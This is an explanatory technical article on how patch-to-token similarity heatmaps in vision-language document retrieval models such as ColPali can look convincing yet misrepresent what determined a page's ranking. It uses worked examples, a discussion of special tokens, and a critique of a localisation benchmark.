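# When patch-to-token similarity heatmaps mislead: the fragility of saliency maps in vision-language retrieval models

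## What a patch-to-token heatmap is

A patch-to-token heatmap is a coloured overlay showing which parts of an image a retrieval model rates most similar to one word of a text query. The model ranks photographs or scanned pages by how well they match the query, and people use the heatmap to explain why it returned a particular image. The heatmap is a kind of saliency map, which shows how important each region of an input is to a model's output.

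Georgiou (2025), in *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval via Patch-to-Region Relevance Propagation*, gives "What was the Q3 revenue?" as a typical query. Suppose an analyst runs it on a collection of scanned financial reports, and the search tool returns one page with the squares around a single table cell highlighted in red. The red squares mark a place on the page. Whether they also show why the page was returned depends on how the software computes them, and the computation is short enough to follow in full. Users naturally take the red as the reason, and vendors encourage them to. The search company Elastic, for example, writes that with models of this type "we can determine where and why a document matches".

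### From page to overlay

The standard example is ColPali, a model that searches page images without first extracting their text. *ColPali* (Faysse, Sibille and colleagues, 2024) presents both the model and the heatmap overlay.

ColPali first resizes the page to 448 × 448 pixels and cuts it into 1,024 square patches, each 14 pixels wide, arranged in 32 rows and 32 columns. The patches are numbered from zero, left to right and top to bottom, so the software can convert any patch's number into its place on the page. Patch 73, for example, is in row 2 and column 9, also counting from zero. Zimmermann and Boussard (2025), in *Needle in a Patched Haystack*, work through these steps for a page of 1,113 × 1,255 pixels. Each patch of that page covers about 35 × 39 of the original pixels, enough for a few characters of ordinary print.

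An image encoder then turns every patch into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the encoder's design, the vision transformer. It uses a network designed for text, which processes a sentence as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), but gives it patches instead. A learned matrix converts each patch's pixel values into a starting vector, the network adds a second learned vector that encodes the patch's position, and the sequence passes through a stack of layers. ColPali's image encoder, SigLIP, has 27 layers and produces 1,152 numbers per patch. A language model, Gemma-2B, processes these further, and a final matrix reduces each patch embedding to 128 numbers.

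A tokenizer splits the query into tokens, which skip the image encoder. The same language model and final matrix then produce 128 numbers for each token. Tokens don't always match words. In Zimmermann and Boussard's figures, "Kazakhstan" is one token for ColPali but three ("Kaz", "akh", "stan") for Gemma-3, a general-purpose vision-language model.

Patches and tokens now lie in the same 128-dimensional space, and the software compares them by cosine similarity:

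$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Here $u$ is the embedding of one query token and $v$ is the embedding of one patch. The dot product $u \cdot v$ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and $\|u\|$ and $\|v\|$ are their lengths. The value is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

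Comparing one token with 1,024 patches gives 1,024 similarities, which form the similarity map when arranged in the original 32 × 32 grid. The software enlarges this grid to the size of the image and lays it over the page in colour. To cover 200,704 pixels with 1,024 values, it fills in intermediate values between neighbouring patches (interpolation), so the soft contours on the screen are finer than anything the model computed.

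Each patch-to-token heatmap shows how similar the image patches are to a single token. To make one map for a whole query, Georgiou gives each patch its highest similarity to any of the query's tokens. The combined map can look different from a single token's map.

Faysse and colleagues illustrate the method with the question "Which hour of the day had the highest overall electricity generation in 2019?" In the map for the token "hour", strong responses fall on the printed words "hourly" and "hours" and on the chart's hour axis. They take this as insight into the model's focus. *NeoMME* (2026), which presents a newer retriever, uses the same question and obtains a similar map, but calls it "a qualitative diagnostic, not a complete explanation of the retrieval score".

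### What a patch embedding contains

A coloured square seems to be about the contents of that square. Strictly, it is about the square's embedding, and the two come apart because of self-attention, the operation by which a transformer layer passes information between positions. For patch $i$, the layer computes a weight $A_{ij}$ for every patch $j$ in the image, including $i$ itself. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The layer then forms the weighted sum

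$$\sum_j A_{ij}\, v_j$$

where $v_j$ is a transformed copy of patch $j$'s current vector, and combines the result with the vector of patch $i$. After one layer, the vector of a patch already contains something of every patch that had a sizeable weight. The next layer mixes these mixtures.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues measured how far this mixing reaches in practice. For each attention head (one of several copies of the operation that run in parallel), they computed the average distance across the image over which it collects information. In the lowest layers, some heads drew on most of the image while others stayed local, and the distance grew with depth. ColPali adds a second round of mixing, since its language model also lets every patch draw on every other.

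In *Reproducibility, Replicability, and Insights into Visual Document Retrieval with Late Interaction*, Qiao, Ju and colleagues (2025) looked up which patch each token matched best for the query "What services does Health Team Works provide?" "Works" matched a patch containing the printed word. "Health" and "team" each matched the patch just above the one containing the word. "Provide" matched a patch containing the letters "ctices" and also a patch of plain white background. This is only one query, read by eye, and print that straddles two patches could explain the near misses, but not the match to the white background.

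### One vector per image, or one per patch

Whether the similarities in a heatmap contribute to the model's score depends on the model's design. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim et al., 2021) introduced CLIP, a dual encoder in which one network encodes the image as a single vector and another does the same for the text. CLIP compares the image and text only at the end, and the score is the cosine similarity of their two vectors.

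The text vector comes from the end marker, a special token that the system adds to the user's text. The image vector also comes from a special token, as *The CLIP Model is Secretly an Image-to-Prompt Converter* (2023) explains. In a vision transformer, this "class token" passes through the layers alongside the patches and picks up information from them by self-attention. CLIP's training, on 400 million image–text pairs, compared only these two summary vectors. No individual patch has a term in the score, so a patch heatmap for CLIP requires comparisons that the score doesn't include.

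Late interaction, which Khattab and Zaharia (2020), in *ColBERT*, developed for text search, also encodes the two sides separately, so a search engine can process its documents ahead of time. But it keeps one embedding per token and compares them only at the end. ColPali carries this over to patches. The score, MaxSim, is

$$\mathrm{MaxSim}(q,d) = \sum_{i=1}^{N_q} \; \max_{1 \le j \le N_d} \; q_i \cdot d_j$$

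where

- $q$ is the query and $d$ the page;
- $q_i$ is the embedding of the $i$-th query token, and $N_q$ is the number of query tokens;
- $d_j$ is the $j$-th embedding stored for the page, and $N_d$ is the number of stored embeddings.

Khattab and Zaharia scale every embedding to length 1, which makes the dot product equal to the cosine similarity. The score is the sum of each query token's highest similarity to any patch. Here is an invented example with two tokens and three patches.

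| Query token | Patch 1 | Patch 2 | Patch 3 | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Q3" | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| "revenue" | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The page scores 0.8 + 0.7 = 1.5. The three patch values in each row are the similarity map of that token.

For ColPali, $N_d$ is 1,030 rather than 1,024 because every page also has six embeddings for a fixed instruction, "Describe the image". The query has its own special tokens.

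Storing so many vectors takes 257.5 kilobytes per page but makes retrieval considerably more accurate. Faysse and colleagues trained a sister model, BiPali, that averages the patch embeddings into one vector, and compared it with ColPali on ten document-search tasks. They measured ranking quality over the first five results with nDCG, which rewards placing relevant documents near the top. On a scale up to 100, BiPali averaged 58.8 and ColPali 81.3. New page retrievers such as *Argus-Retriever* (2026) still use MaxSim, while *NeoMME* averages the maxima instead of adding them.

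A failed experiment by Faysse and colleagues is more directly relevant to heatmaps. They tried late interaction on SigLIP alone, a dual encoder like CLIP. Off-the-shelf SigLIP, comparing one image vector with one text vector, averaged 51.4 on the ten tasks, but the version trained for late interaction averaged 2.5. They attribute the collapse to SigLIP's original training, which optimised the summary vector and not the individual patch and token embeddings. So a model can match images to texts tolerably well while its patch-to-token similarities are nearly useless for retrieval. ColPali's training, by contrast, acted on the similarities that its maps display, which is probably the best reason to take those maps seriously.

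### Plausible, faithful, stable

A heatmap can look right and still misrepresent how the model reached its score. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers often conflate an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, with its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. A retrieval heatmap is plausible to the extent that it agrees with what people consider the relevant evidence, and faithful to the extent that it shows what the score depended on.

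A heatmap that highlights the Q3 revenue cell is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the page ranked first because of the company name in its header. A heatmap can also be faithful but implausible, as when it highlights a blank margin whose patch embeddings drove the score.

Stability is how little a map changes when the input changes in ways that should not matter, such as a slightly wider margin. Jacovi and Goldberg connect it to faithfulness through an assumption they find throughout the literature, that a model which makes similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly in both cases. If so, a method that produces different explanations for such a pair is unfaithful. But a stable method is not necessarily faithful, since a map that always colours the middle of the page is stable and explains nothing about the model.

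Jacovi and Goldberg argue that asking people whether a map is faithful won't work, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the map. Usefulness doesn't show that a map is faithful either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with it, although the highlights reflect nothing of the model's reasoning. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this property utility and distinguishes it from faithfulness.

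Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will be faithful on every input, and they call for measuring faithfulness by degree instead of as a yes or no. That seems right for heatmaps. One misleading heatmap proves little, and it is more useful to know how often heatmaps mislead and on what kinds of image.

### Similarity, attention and gradients

Overlays from quite different calculations look much alike. A similarity map shows how closely the final embedding of each patch aligns with that of a token. An attention map shows how heavily one part of the network weights information from another. *Towards Natural Language-Based Document Image Retrieval* (2025) contains an attention map from a second-stage model, which re-ranks the first search results by letting query and image exchange information through attention. The overlay shows the weights on the image, which are high around the phrase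 "SALEM Lights 100 tar level developments" from the query.

A gradient-based saliency map shows how much the score would rise or fall if part of the input changed very slightly. Perturbation methods, which Sun also lists, make larger changes by deleting, masking or replacing part of the input, then record how the output changes.

Zimmermann and Boussard argue that one kind of map can't substitute for another. Attention weights depend on learned projections and on a normalisation across all patches, so a patch may be very similar to a token and still receive little attention. They also hold that cosine similarity has no direct link to the model's decision, whereas gradients and perturbation tests do. That claim is too strong for ColPali, because MaxSim computes the score from these similarities. Their criticism is stronger when applied to the patch embeddings, which contain information from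 the whole page. A high similarity therefore doesn't show how much the score would fall if the print in that patch were removed.

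## ColPali: what the heatmap leaves out of the score

ColPali's heatmaps have an advantage over most saliency maps, since they display the same similarities from which MaxSim computes the score.

### The case for the map

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and publishes software for running them, makes the boldest claim for such maps. Its *Multi-Vector (Late Interaction) Embedding Models with Sentence Transformers* (2026) points out that every part of a late-interaction score belongs to one query token and one document embedding, so users can learn why a document ranked where it did "precisely, rather than by eye". Its example pairs a page of US budget outlays from 1971 with a question about spending on water resources and power. The brightest patch for the token "water" lies on the chart bar labelled "Water Resources & Power".

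In a more surprising example from the *ColPali* paper, the query is a French question about what part of Kazakhstan's oil production comes from offshore fields. In the map for the token "Kazakhstan", all the patches containing the word are bright, and so is the patch around "Kashagan", the name of an offshore field in that country. The scorer did compute that high similarity, whatever its cause. The paper takes it as a sign of world knowledge, but the patch could also have picked up "Kazakhstan" from the surrounding text through self-attention.

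The software also supports the claim. In the sample code that Faysse, Sibille and Wu publish with ColPali's official package, *colpali-engine 0.3.17* (2026), the mapping function takes the same kind of query and page embeddings as the scoring function and uses no second model or gradient.

The heatmap shows the last step of the calculation exactly, provided it uses the vectors the search engine stored. Many engines compress these vectors. One method, token pooling, replaces similar patch embeddings with their average. ColPali keeps 97.8% of its retrieval performance with a third of the vectors, and *NeoMME*'s smaller model keeps 99.2% with about a tenth. After pooling, the scorer compares "revenue" with an average of several patches, possibly from different parts of the page, so a heatmap drawn from the original embeddings shows similarities that the search never used.

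### A worked example with two pages

Even with an uncompressed index, a heatmap of exact numbers can mislead readers about what decided the ranking. In an invented example, the query is "revenue 2019", to which the system adds one padding token. Page A has four patches, and page B is the only other candidate.

| Query token | A, patch 1 | A, patch 2 | A, patch 3 | A, patch 4 | Highest on A | Highest on B |
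|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "revenue" | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| "2019" | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| padding | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| **Score** | | | | | **1.48** | **1.32** |

Page A ranks first. On a shared colour scale, its map for "revenue" is bright on patches 1 to 3, its map for "2019" is dim everywhere, and patch 4 is dark in both. A reader would conclude from these maps that page A ranks first because of the revenue content in patches 1 to 3.

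Now delete one patch vector at a time from the index and compute the score again. (Blanking the patch's pixels would be a different test, since it would also change the other patches' embeddings.)

| Deleted vector | Token for which it was the best match | New score of page A | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch 1 | "revenue" | 1.46 | 0.02 |
| Patch 2 | none | 1.48 | 0 |
| Patch 3 | "2019" | 1.47 | 0.01 |
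| Patch 4 | padding | 1.05 | 0.43 |

Deleting the brightest patch hardly matters. Deleting the dark one drops page A below page B.

The cost follows a simple rule. Write $m_i$ for the highest similarity of query token $i$ on the page and $m_i'$ for the second highest. Then

$$\mathrm{cost}(j) = \sum_{i \,:\, j \text{ is the best match for } i} (m_i - m_i')$$

Removing the best-matching patch lowers a query token's score only by that patch's lead over the runner-up, however bright the patch is. Patch 1 scores 0.62 for "revenue" and patch 2 scores 0.60, so removing patch 1 lowers the score by only 0.02. A single patch therefore often matters least in a bright region, where its neighbours can replace it.

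Deleting patches one at a time can also mislead, because it underrates the bright region as a whole. Deleting patches 1, 2 and 3 together lowers the score by 0.44, slightly more than deleting patch 4 does. The two word maps' main omission is patch 4.

### Similarities below the maximum

MaxSim uses very few of the similarities it computes. In one of Hugging Face's examples, comparing a query's 25 embeddings with a page's 755 gives 18,875 similarities, of which at most 25 enter the score. A single-token map shows hundreds of values, but only one counts towards the score, and the usual colouring doesn't mark it.

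Maps for the whole query can be even harder to read. Sentence Transformers' *Interpretability*, the documentation for the library's heatmap tool, explains that the default setting adds up every token's similarity at each patch, and warns that the result is not an attribution of the MaxSim score. Qdrant's *Visual Interpretability of ColPali*, a tutorial from a vector database company, gives each patch its highest similarity to any query token and calls this the patch's contribution to the score. But in the worked example, patch 2 would get 0.60 although it contributes nothing. Patch 4, which supplies more than a third of the score, would get 0.55, the lowest value of the four, and the tutorial's colour scale would make it the darkest.

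The lower similarities may still be informative about relevance. A page with ten good matches for "revenue" seems a better result than a page with one, but MaxSim counts only the best match on each page. Edy, Conti and Macé (2026), in *Working Notes on Late Interaction Dynamics*, looked for evidence of this in text retrieval. They took 201 queries for which the model ColBERT-Zero had failed to place the relevant passage in its top ten. For each query, they sorted each passage's token similarities from highest to lowest and compared the relevant passage with three irrelevant ones, including the top-ranked one. If MaxSim were discarding useful evidence, the relevant passage's similarities should have caught up with the others' somewhere below the highest value.

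On one dataset, NanoArguAna, the relevant passages had higher similarities than the passages ranked above them, from roughly the top tenth of tokens downwards. But this result is based on 15 queries, and the pattern disappeared in the average over all datasets. A second model, jina-embeddings-v4, didn't show it on any dataset. Successful searches showed no clear pattern either. Edy and colleagues conclude that MaxSim makes efficient use of the similarities.

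This result supports MaxSim but casts doubt on a common way of reading heatmaps. If it also holds for page images, which the experiments didn't include, a large bright area is no better evidence of relevance than a single bright patch.

There is some reason to expect images to behave differently. *ColMate* (2025) observes that tokens in a text usually line up with words, whereas a patch may cover several words or only part of one. The best-matching patch can then be partly an accident of where the grid lines fall. *ColMate* therefore trains its model with a score that averages the $K$ highest similarities for each query token:

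$$\mathrm{TopKSim}(q,d) = \sum_{i} \frac{1}{K} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{I}_i} q_i \cdot d_j$$

where $\mathcal{I}_i$ is the set of the $K$ best-matching patches for token $i$. The aim is to make the model rely less on single patches. With $K = 2$, the padding token's share of page A's score would fall from 0.55 to 0.335, while "revenue" would lose only 0.01. For actual searches, however, *ColMate* goes back to MaxSim because it retrieves better. Training of this kind may well make the bright areas more meaningful, but one patch per token still decides the score.

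### The rival page

A ranking depends on how pages' scores compare, which a heatmap of one page can't show. Page A outscores page B by 0.16, the sum of differences of −0.02 for "revenue", −0.02 for "2019" and +0.20 for padding. The brightest spot on page A therefore marks a match that scores lower than page B's match for the same token.

ColPali's training also works on differences. For each query in a training batch, let $s^+$ be the score of the correct page and $s^-$ the highest score of any other page in the batch. Training minimises the average of

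$$\log\left(1 + e^{\,s^- - s^+}\right)$$

ColPali's training loss depends only on the difference between the correct page's score and that of the highest-scoring incorrect page, so it doesn't directly penalize a query token for adding a large, nearly constant amount to every page's score.

Such amounts seem to be common. Hugging Face gives a text example with the query "Which planet is known as the Red Planet?" A sentence about Mars scores 11.11, and one about Saturn, which mentions that people sometimes mistake it for the Red Planet, scores 11.08. Hugging Face explains that almost any document contains a tolerable match for each query token, so scores start well above zero. It adds that token embeddings tend to cluster in a narrow range of directions, so even unrelated pairs have high similarity.

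Scores for page images can be more clearly separated, though not always. In a test with four pages, the right page scored 14.72 and the runner-up 7.20 on a question about the year of maximum total outlay. On a question about the variable on a graph's vertical axis, the top two scores were 13.87 and 12.31, so a page that was not the answer scored 89% as high as the winner. A heatmap of the winning page would show where its 13.87 came from, but would not isolate the 1.56-point margin that put it first.

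The number of embeddings per document can also affect the score. Edy and colleagues show that in a causal encoder, where each token draws only on the tokens before it, adding text to a passage can never lower its MaxSim score. The existing embeddings don't change, and the new ones can only raise each maximum or leave it the same. On a merged collection of 56,718 text passages, they found that the longer a passage was, the more its presence tended to harm a causal model's rankings. Encoders that also draw on later tokens had this problem only with exceptionally long passages. ColPali stores the same number of embeddings for every page, so no page gains an advantage from having more of them. Newer retrievers often keep more patches for larger images, so a page might rank higher partly because its image is larger.

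Large search systems often use a quick method to draw up a shortlist and apply MaxSim only to that, so some candidates never receive a MaxSim score. When Hugging Face tried this in one database with the default shortlist of 100, the shortlist left out two of the three passages that a full search had ranked highest.

### Tokens that nobody typed

The padding token determined the result of the worked example, and ColPali adds similar tokens to real queries by appending five copies of an otherwise unused token to each one. The *ColPali* paper, following ColBERT, describes them as a soft way of expanding the query or re-weighting its terms. They contribute to the score in the same way as word tokens, but the usual heatmaps omit them. The sample code in *colpali-engine* labels its maps with the tokens of the user's own text, and Sentence Transformers has a function that removes the other tokens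 on the grounds that they "carry attention-sink signals that distort heatmap visualisations". An attention sink is a token that receives a lot of attention regardless of its content.

Leaving these tokens out makes the heatmaps more plausible. It also makes them less faithful, because the scorer doesn't leave them out.

The heatmap can leave out a large part of the score. In a text search that Hugging Face breaks down token by token, three special tokens contribute 22.7% of the winning passage's score. But the training formula shows that a token can contribute a large part of the score without affecting the ranking if it adds about the same amount to every page's score.

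Qiao and colleagues measured the influence on ranking directly. They took ColPali and ColQwen2, a retriever of the same design built on a different vision-language model, and ran both on four of the ten document-search tasks. First they scored pages with all query tokens, then with only the words of the query, then with only the special and prompt tokens. These are their nDCG results for ColPali:

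| Task | All tokens | Query words only | Special tokens only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health documents | 94.0 | 94.3 | 85.5 |
| Scientific figures | 82.2 | 81.9 | 59.7 |
| French environmental reports | 76.0 | 75.4 | 50.6 |
| French tables | 84.1 | 84.4 | 72.6 |

Scoring with only the query words lowered ranking quality by an average of about 0.1% for ColPali and 0.7% for ColQwen2, while scoring with only the special tokens lowered it by about 20% for both. So the reversal in the worked example is possible but not typical. On average, the words alone produce rankings nearly as good as the full score does, which is the best evidence that the omission does little harm.

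In the last column, where the sum includes none of the query's words, ColPali still reaches 85.5 on health documents. The special tokens can't just be adding a constant, or they would rank pages at random. Most likely they pick up the query's meaning from its words inside the language model, then largely repeat what the words contribute. This would explain why removing the special tokens hurts retrieval so little.

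An average can also hide changes in individual rankings. For ColPali, dropping the special tokens raised quality slightly on two tasks and lowered it slightly on the other two, so at least some pages changed places. Qiao and colleagues don't report how many. To check whether two pages changed places for a particular query, a user can compute their scores with and without the special tokens, which takes almost no extra work.

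The tokens may matter more during training. The ColPali paper reports a version trained without them. English results barely changed, but the score on the French environmental reports was 63.4 instead of 73.2, and on the French tables 77.4 instead of 83.9. (The paper's text can be read as giving these differences the other way round, but its table of scores is clear.)

### Embeddings with no place on the page

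ColPali also stores six instruction embeddings with each page. Any of them can be the best match for a query token, but the heatmap can't show them because they don't correspond to any location on the page.

The code in Qdrant's tutorial shows how this can mislead. For each query token, it prints the highest similarity among all 1,030 embeddings and the position of the best match among only the 1,024 patches. If an instruction embedding has the highest similarity, the code prints that similarity next to the location of a patch that scored lower.

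*NeoMME* lists as the first limitation of its map that the score also considers "nonspatial structural positions that cannot be placed on the page". An image of 2,048 × 2,048 pixels gives 64 rows of 64 patches, or 4,096, but the model stores 4,162 embeddings. The other 66 are one marker for the end of each row and two for the start of the input and the image. They are under 2% of the total, but any one of them can supply a query token's maximum similarity. *NeoMME* also cautions that some background patches may be bright because their embeddings have unusually large norms, as in other vision transformers, and not because of anything printed there.

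Other retrievers cut a large page into tiles and add a reduced copy of the whole page to give the model an overview. Qdrant advises leaving the copy's embeddings out of the heatmap, since they don't correspond to specific regions. Unless the index drops them too, they are still included when the score takes each query token's maximum similarity, and an embedding that summarises the page could plausibly supply that maximum quite often.

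*Visual RAG Toolkit* (2026) deletes all non-visual embeddings before storing a page. It describes them as "spurious high-similarity attractors" that inflate scores, and notes that the standard benchmark evaluates models with all of them included. After the deletion, its results sometimes exceeded the published ones, which is modest evidence of better retrieval. The page-side padding it lists among these embeddings probably doesn't inflate scores, because it consists of zero vectors. Their dot product with any query token is 0, so they can supply a query token's maximum similarity only when every real patch has a negative similarity. The deletion has a clearer benefit for heatmaps, because every embedding that can supply the maximum then has a place on the page.

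### Why the best match can be in the wrong place

Suppose a heatmap covers only the winning patches, every maximum comes from a patch, and the special tokens make no difference. The map then accounts for the whole score in terms of patch embeddings, but it still doesn't show which printed content on the page the score depended on.

In the query about Health Team Works, for example, "health" matched the patch above the printed word and "provide" matched white background. Qiao and colleagues also found that "services" and "does" matched the same patch, which contained the word "service". They report that words tend to match patches containing the same text or patches next to them, but they don't explain why the neighbouring patches match.

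A likely explanation is that context mixes across patches. The vector for the patch above "health" can contain a good deal of information about the word below it, and training does not penalise this. MaxSim ignores position, so a match on the neighbouring patch gets the same score as a match on the word itself. The explanation is strongest for blank background patches, which contain no print, so anything in their embeddings that distinguishes one page's content from another's must have come from elsewhere on the page.

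Qiao and colleagues also observed that special tokens often match white background, as the padding token might in the worked example. Suppose patch 4 of page A is blank, but its embedding encodes a summary of the revenue figures in patches 1 to 3. Deleting its vector lowers the page's score by 0.43 and reverses the ranking, even though the figures behind the match are printed in the three bright patches. The word maps would then highlight the part of the page that mattered, but they wouldn't show that its content affected the score through patch 4.

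## Finding one marked patch: the Needle-in-a-Patched-Haystack tests

To check whether a heatmap's brightest patch is in the right place, a tester has to know where that place is. People may disagree about this on an ordinary page, since a word can appear several times with related material around it. Zimmermann and Boussard of Craft AI avoid the problem by generating artificial pages with a single marked spot. Their benchmark is named after Kamradt's 2023 test, which hides a few words in a very long text and checks whether a language model can retrieve them. In their version, the needle is one patch and the haystack is the rest of the page.

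### The test pages

The benchmark has four sets of pages, which the paper presents in ascending order of difficulty:

- *Patch*: one black patch on a page of white ones.
- *Single-word*: the marked patch contains a word in high-contrast print, and the rest of the page is blank.
- *Multi-words*: the other patches contain a second word, the distractor.
- *Text*: the other patches contain lorem ipsum, the Latin-like filler that designers use.

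Each page is laid out on the tested model's patch grid, so the marked square never straddles two patches. Content on real pages isn't aligned this way, which is partly why *ColMate* trained its model on averages of several patches. Legible print doesn't always fit into one patch, so when the target word covers several, a hit on any of them counts.

Zimmermann and Boussard drew the word pairs from 2,000 English adjectives and ten invented words. They measured closeness in meaning with fastText, an older model that represents each word as a vector of 300 numbers. Two words count as related if the cosine similarity of their vectors is above 0.7, and as unrelated if it is between −0.1 and 0.1. The tests use ten pairs of each kind.

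The software places the target at each position in the grid and computes a similarity map each time. Averaging the results by position shows where on the page a model finds the target. The software runs 20 iterations for each setting, with different word pairs in the tests that use them.

The three models are ColPali v1.2, ColQwen2 v1.0 and Gemma-3-4B. ColPali has its usual 1,024 patches. ColQwen2 adapts its grid to the shape of the image and keeps fewer than 768 embeddings. Gemma-3 condenses 4,096 patches into 256. ColPali and ColQwen2 rank pages by MaxSim. Gemma-3 generates text and wasn't trained for retrieval, so its patch-to-token similarities aren't part of any score.

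### Four measures

Let $s_i$ be the similarity of patch $i$ to the query word, $I$ the set of target patches, and $i_{\max}$ the brightest patch on the map. The grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns, and $p_i$ is the position of patch $i$ in it. The measures are

$$\mathrm{Accuracy} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } i_{\max} \in I \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad\quad \mathrm{Score} = \frac{1}{|I|}\sum_{i \in I} s_i$$

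$$\mathrm{Rank} = \frac{\text{number of patches } j \text{ with } s_j > \max_{i \in I} s_i}{HW}$$

$$\mathrm{Distance} = \frac{\min_{i \in I} \lVert p_{i_{\max}} - p_i \rVert}{\sqrt{(H-1)^2 + (W-1)^2}}$$

Rank is the share of patches brighter than the target. Distance is the gap between the brightest patch and the target, as a fraction of the grid's diagonal. For both, 0 is best. "Score" is the average similarity of the target patches. It is unrelated to the page's MaxSim score, so "target similarity" is a clearer name.

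An invented 3 × 3 map shows how the measures can disagree. The target is in the bottom-left corner.

| | Column 0 | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 0 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.22 |
| Row 1 | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Row 2 | **0.30** (target) | 0.25 | 0.12 |

The brightest patch, at 0.35, is not the target, so accuracy is 0. Target similarity is 0.30, only slightly lower. Two of the nine patches are brighter than the target, which gives a rank of 0.22. The brightest patch is two rows and one column away from the target, so the distance is √5/√8, or 0.79. A viewer would see a hot spot on the wrong side of the page, although the target is the third brightest patch.

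Zimmermann and Boussard compare the models with random guessing. On a 32 × 32 grid with a single target patch, a random guess has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. Random guessing gives an average rank of about 0.5 and an average distance of a little under 0.4.

### The black square

ColPali's brightest patch never coincides with the black square, wherever the square is. This accuracy is no better than chance, but not clearly worse, since a random guess at each of the 1,024 positions would produce one hit on average and none about 37% of the time. The 20 runs probably add little, because nothing in this set seems to vary between iterations. The other measures are more informative.

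Zimmermann and Boussard write that the square is nevertheless among the top-ranked patches, but this is true only at some positions. The colour scale of their rank map runs from 0.01, where about ten patches are brighter than the square, to 0.98, where about 1,000 are and the square is among the dimmest on the page. Target similarity ranges from −0.13 to 0.37. The distance between the square and the peak is close to 0 at some positions, where the two must lie within about two patches of each other, and reaches 0.8 at others.

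The main text doesn't specify the query used with the black square. This matters a good deal because the map should peak on the square if the query was "black", but not necessarily if it was an unrelated word.

The white patches all have identical pixels, so any difference in their similarities must come from their positions or from information that self-attention has passed between patches. This makes the Patch set very good for detecting position effects, although it poorly represents real document search. The set may also show an effect that *ColPali* reports on a real page, where a few white patches are bright in the map for "Kazakhstan". *ColPali* attributes this to the model reusing such patches to store information about the whole image. On a page that is blank except for one black square, such a patch could plausibly hold enough information about the square to score higher than the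 square itself.

The clearest position effect in ColPali is an O-shaped group of patches near the bottom-left corner, where results differ from those on the rest of the page. Results are also poor along the borders. Zimmermann and Boussard trace the O to the image encoder, which they call faulty in this region. Their evidence includes a picture of the encoder's output for the Kazakhstan page, so the fault isn't confined to blank pages. But the picture shows only the average of each patch's 1,152 numbers, which can show that a region is unusual but not what is wrong with it.

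ColQwen2 has a different pattern. On the Patch set, it always finds the square at some positions and never at others, and a grid of very bright squares appears. On the Single-word set, the results form a smooth gradient concentrated in the bottom-left area. Accuracy doesn't exceed 0.50 at any position, so even where ColQwen2 does best, at least half of its maps peak on blank paper instead of the page's only word.

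The paper suggests three possible causes but tests none of them: the way the models encode position, biases in the training data, and the transformer design itself. For ColQwen2, a bug in the plotting software is another possible cause. Version 0.3.10 of ColPali's official package, released in April 2025, fixed the functions that build similarity maps for this model, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of colpali-engine*. An error in arranging a list of embeddings back into a grid could put bright values in the wrong places even if the model had none there. Zimmermann and Boussard don't state which version they used, or whether they used these functions, so the test is worth rerunning with current software.

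Position effects don't necessarily harm the ranking. A spuriously bright patch always shows in the heatmap, but it doesn't change the MaxSim score as long as a genuine match is brighter. If no genuine match is brighter, the score uses the spurious patch instead.

### Fuller pages, better maps

Accuracy rose steadily and distance fell as the pages came to look more like documents. The models located targets best among filler text, which was supposed to be the hardest case. Zimmermann and Boussard conclude that "realism matters", meaning that a model's map is better the closer the page is to its training data.

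This is the most encouraging result for people who use heatmaps on real pages, and I expect the direction to hold up, but two features of the design probably exaggerate it. A word may cover several patches while a black square covers only one, so there are more ways to score a hit in the word tests. In the Text set, the target is also an English word (or occasionally an invented one) among pseudo-Latin, which makes it easier to pick out than one line of a financial report among others.

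The trend in rank differs between models. ColPali's rank improves steadily, ColQwen2's gets worse from set to set and then improves sharply on the Text pages, and Gemma-3's has no clear direction. Zimmermann and Boussard infer that ColQwen2's similarities rise across the whole map, including on irrelevant patches. Its peak can therefore be right more often while much of the page is bright, which would mislead viewers who look at the overall brightness instead of the peak.

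Gemma-3 does best on single words, while ColPali and ColQwen2 do better on text-rich pages. That fits the idea that retrieval training improved their localisation on documents. But none of the test pages are real documents, and the paper leaves scanned documents to future work. Georgiou's *Spatially-Grounded Document Retrieval* already relies on ColPali's maps to select text regions on real pages.

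### Related words

The Multi-words set also shows whether a distractor does more harm when it is related in meaning to the target. These are the changes in the averages from unrelated to related pairs:

| Model | Change in target similarity | Change in rank |
|---|---|---|
| ColPali | −0.097 | +0.032 (worse) |
| ColQwen2 | +0.015 | +0.087 (worse) |
| Gemma-3 | +0.011 | −0.144 (better) |

With related distractors, about 33 more of ColPali's 1,024 patches are brighter than the target, while about 37 fewer of Gemma-3's 256 patches are. ColQwen2's target becomes slightly more similar to the query but drops in rank, so the distractors' similarity must have increased more.

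Zimmermann and Boussard hypothesise that training for late interaction encourages word-by-word matching and so makes a model more easily confused by related words. The comparison can't establish this, because Gemma-3 also differs from the two retrievers in its language model and grid size. A fairer test would compare one model before and after retrieval training. A suitable candidate is ColNetraEmbed, a late-interaction retriever built on the same Gemma-3-4B and included in the model list that Faysse and colleagues publish with their software.

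Ten pairs of each kind is also a small sample, however many positions are tested. The paper samples related and unrelated pairs separately, apparently without keeping the target words the same, so some of the difference may come from the targets rather than the distractors. fastText builds its vectors partly from sequences of letters, so words with very similar vectors may also look alike in print, which could confuse a model that takes pixels as input.

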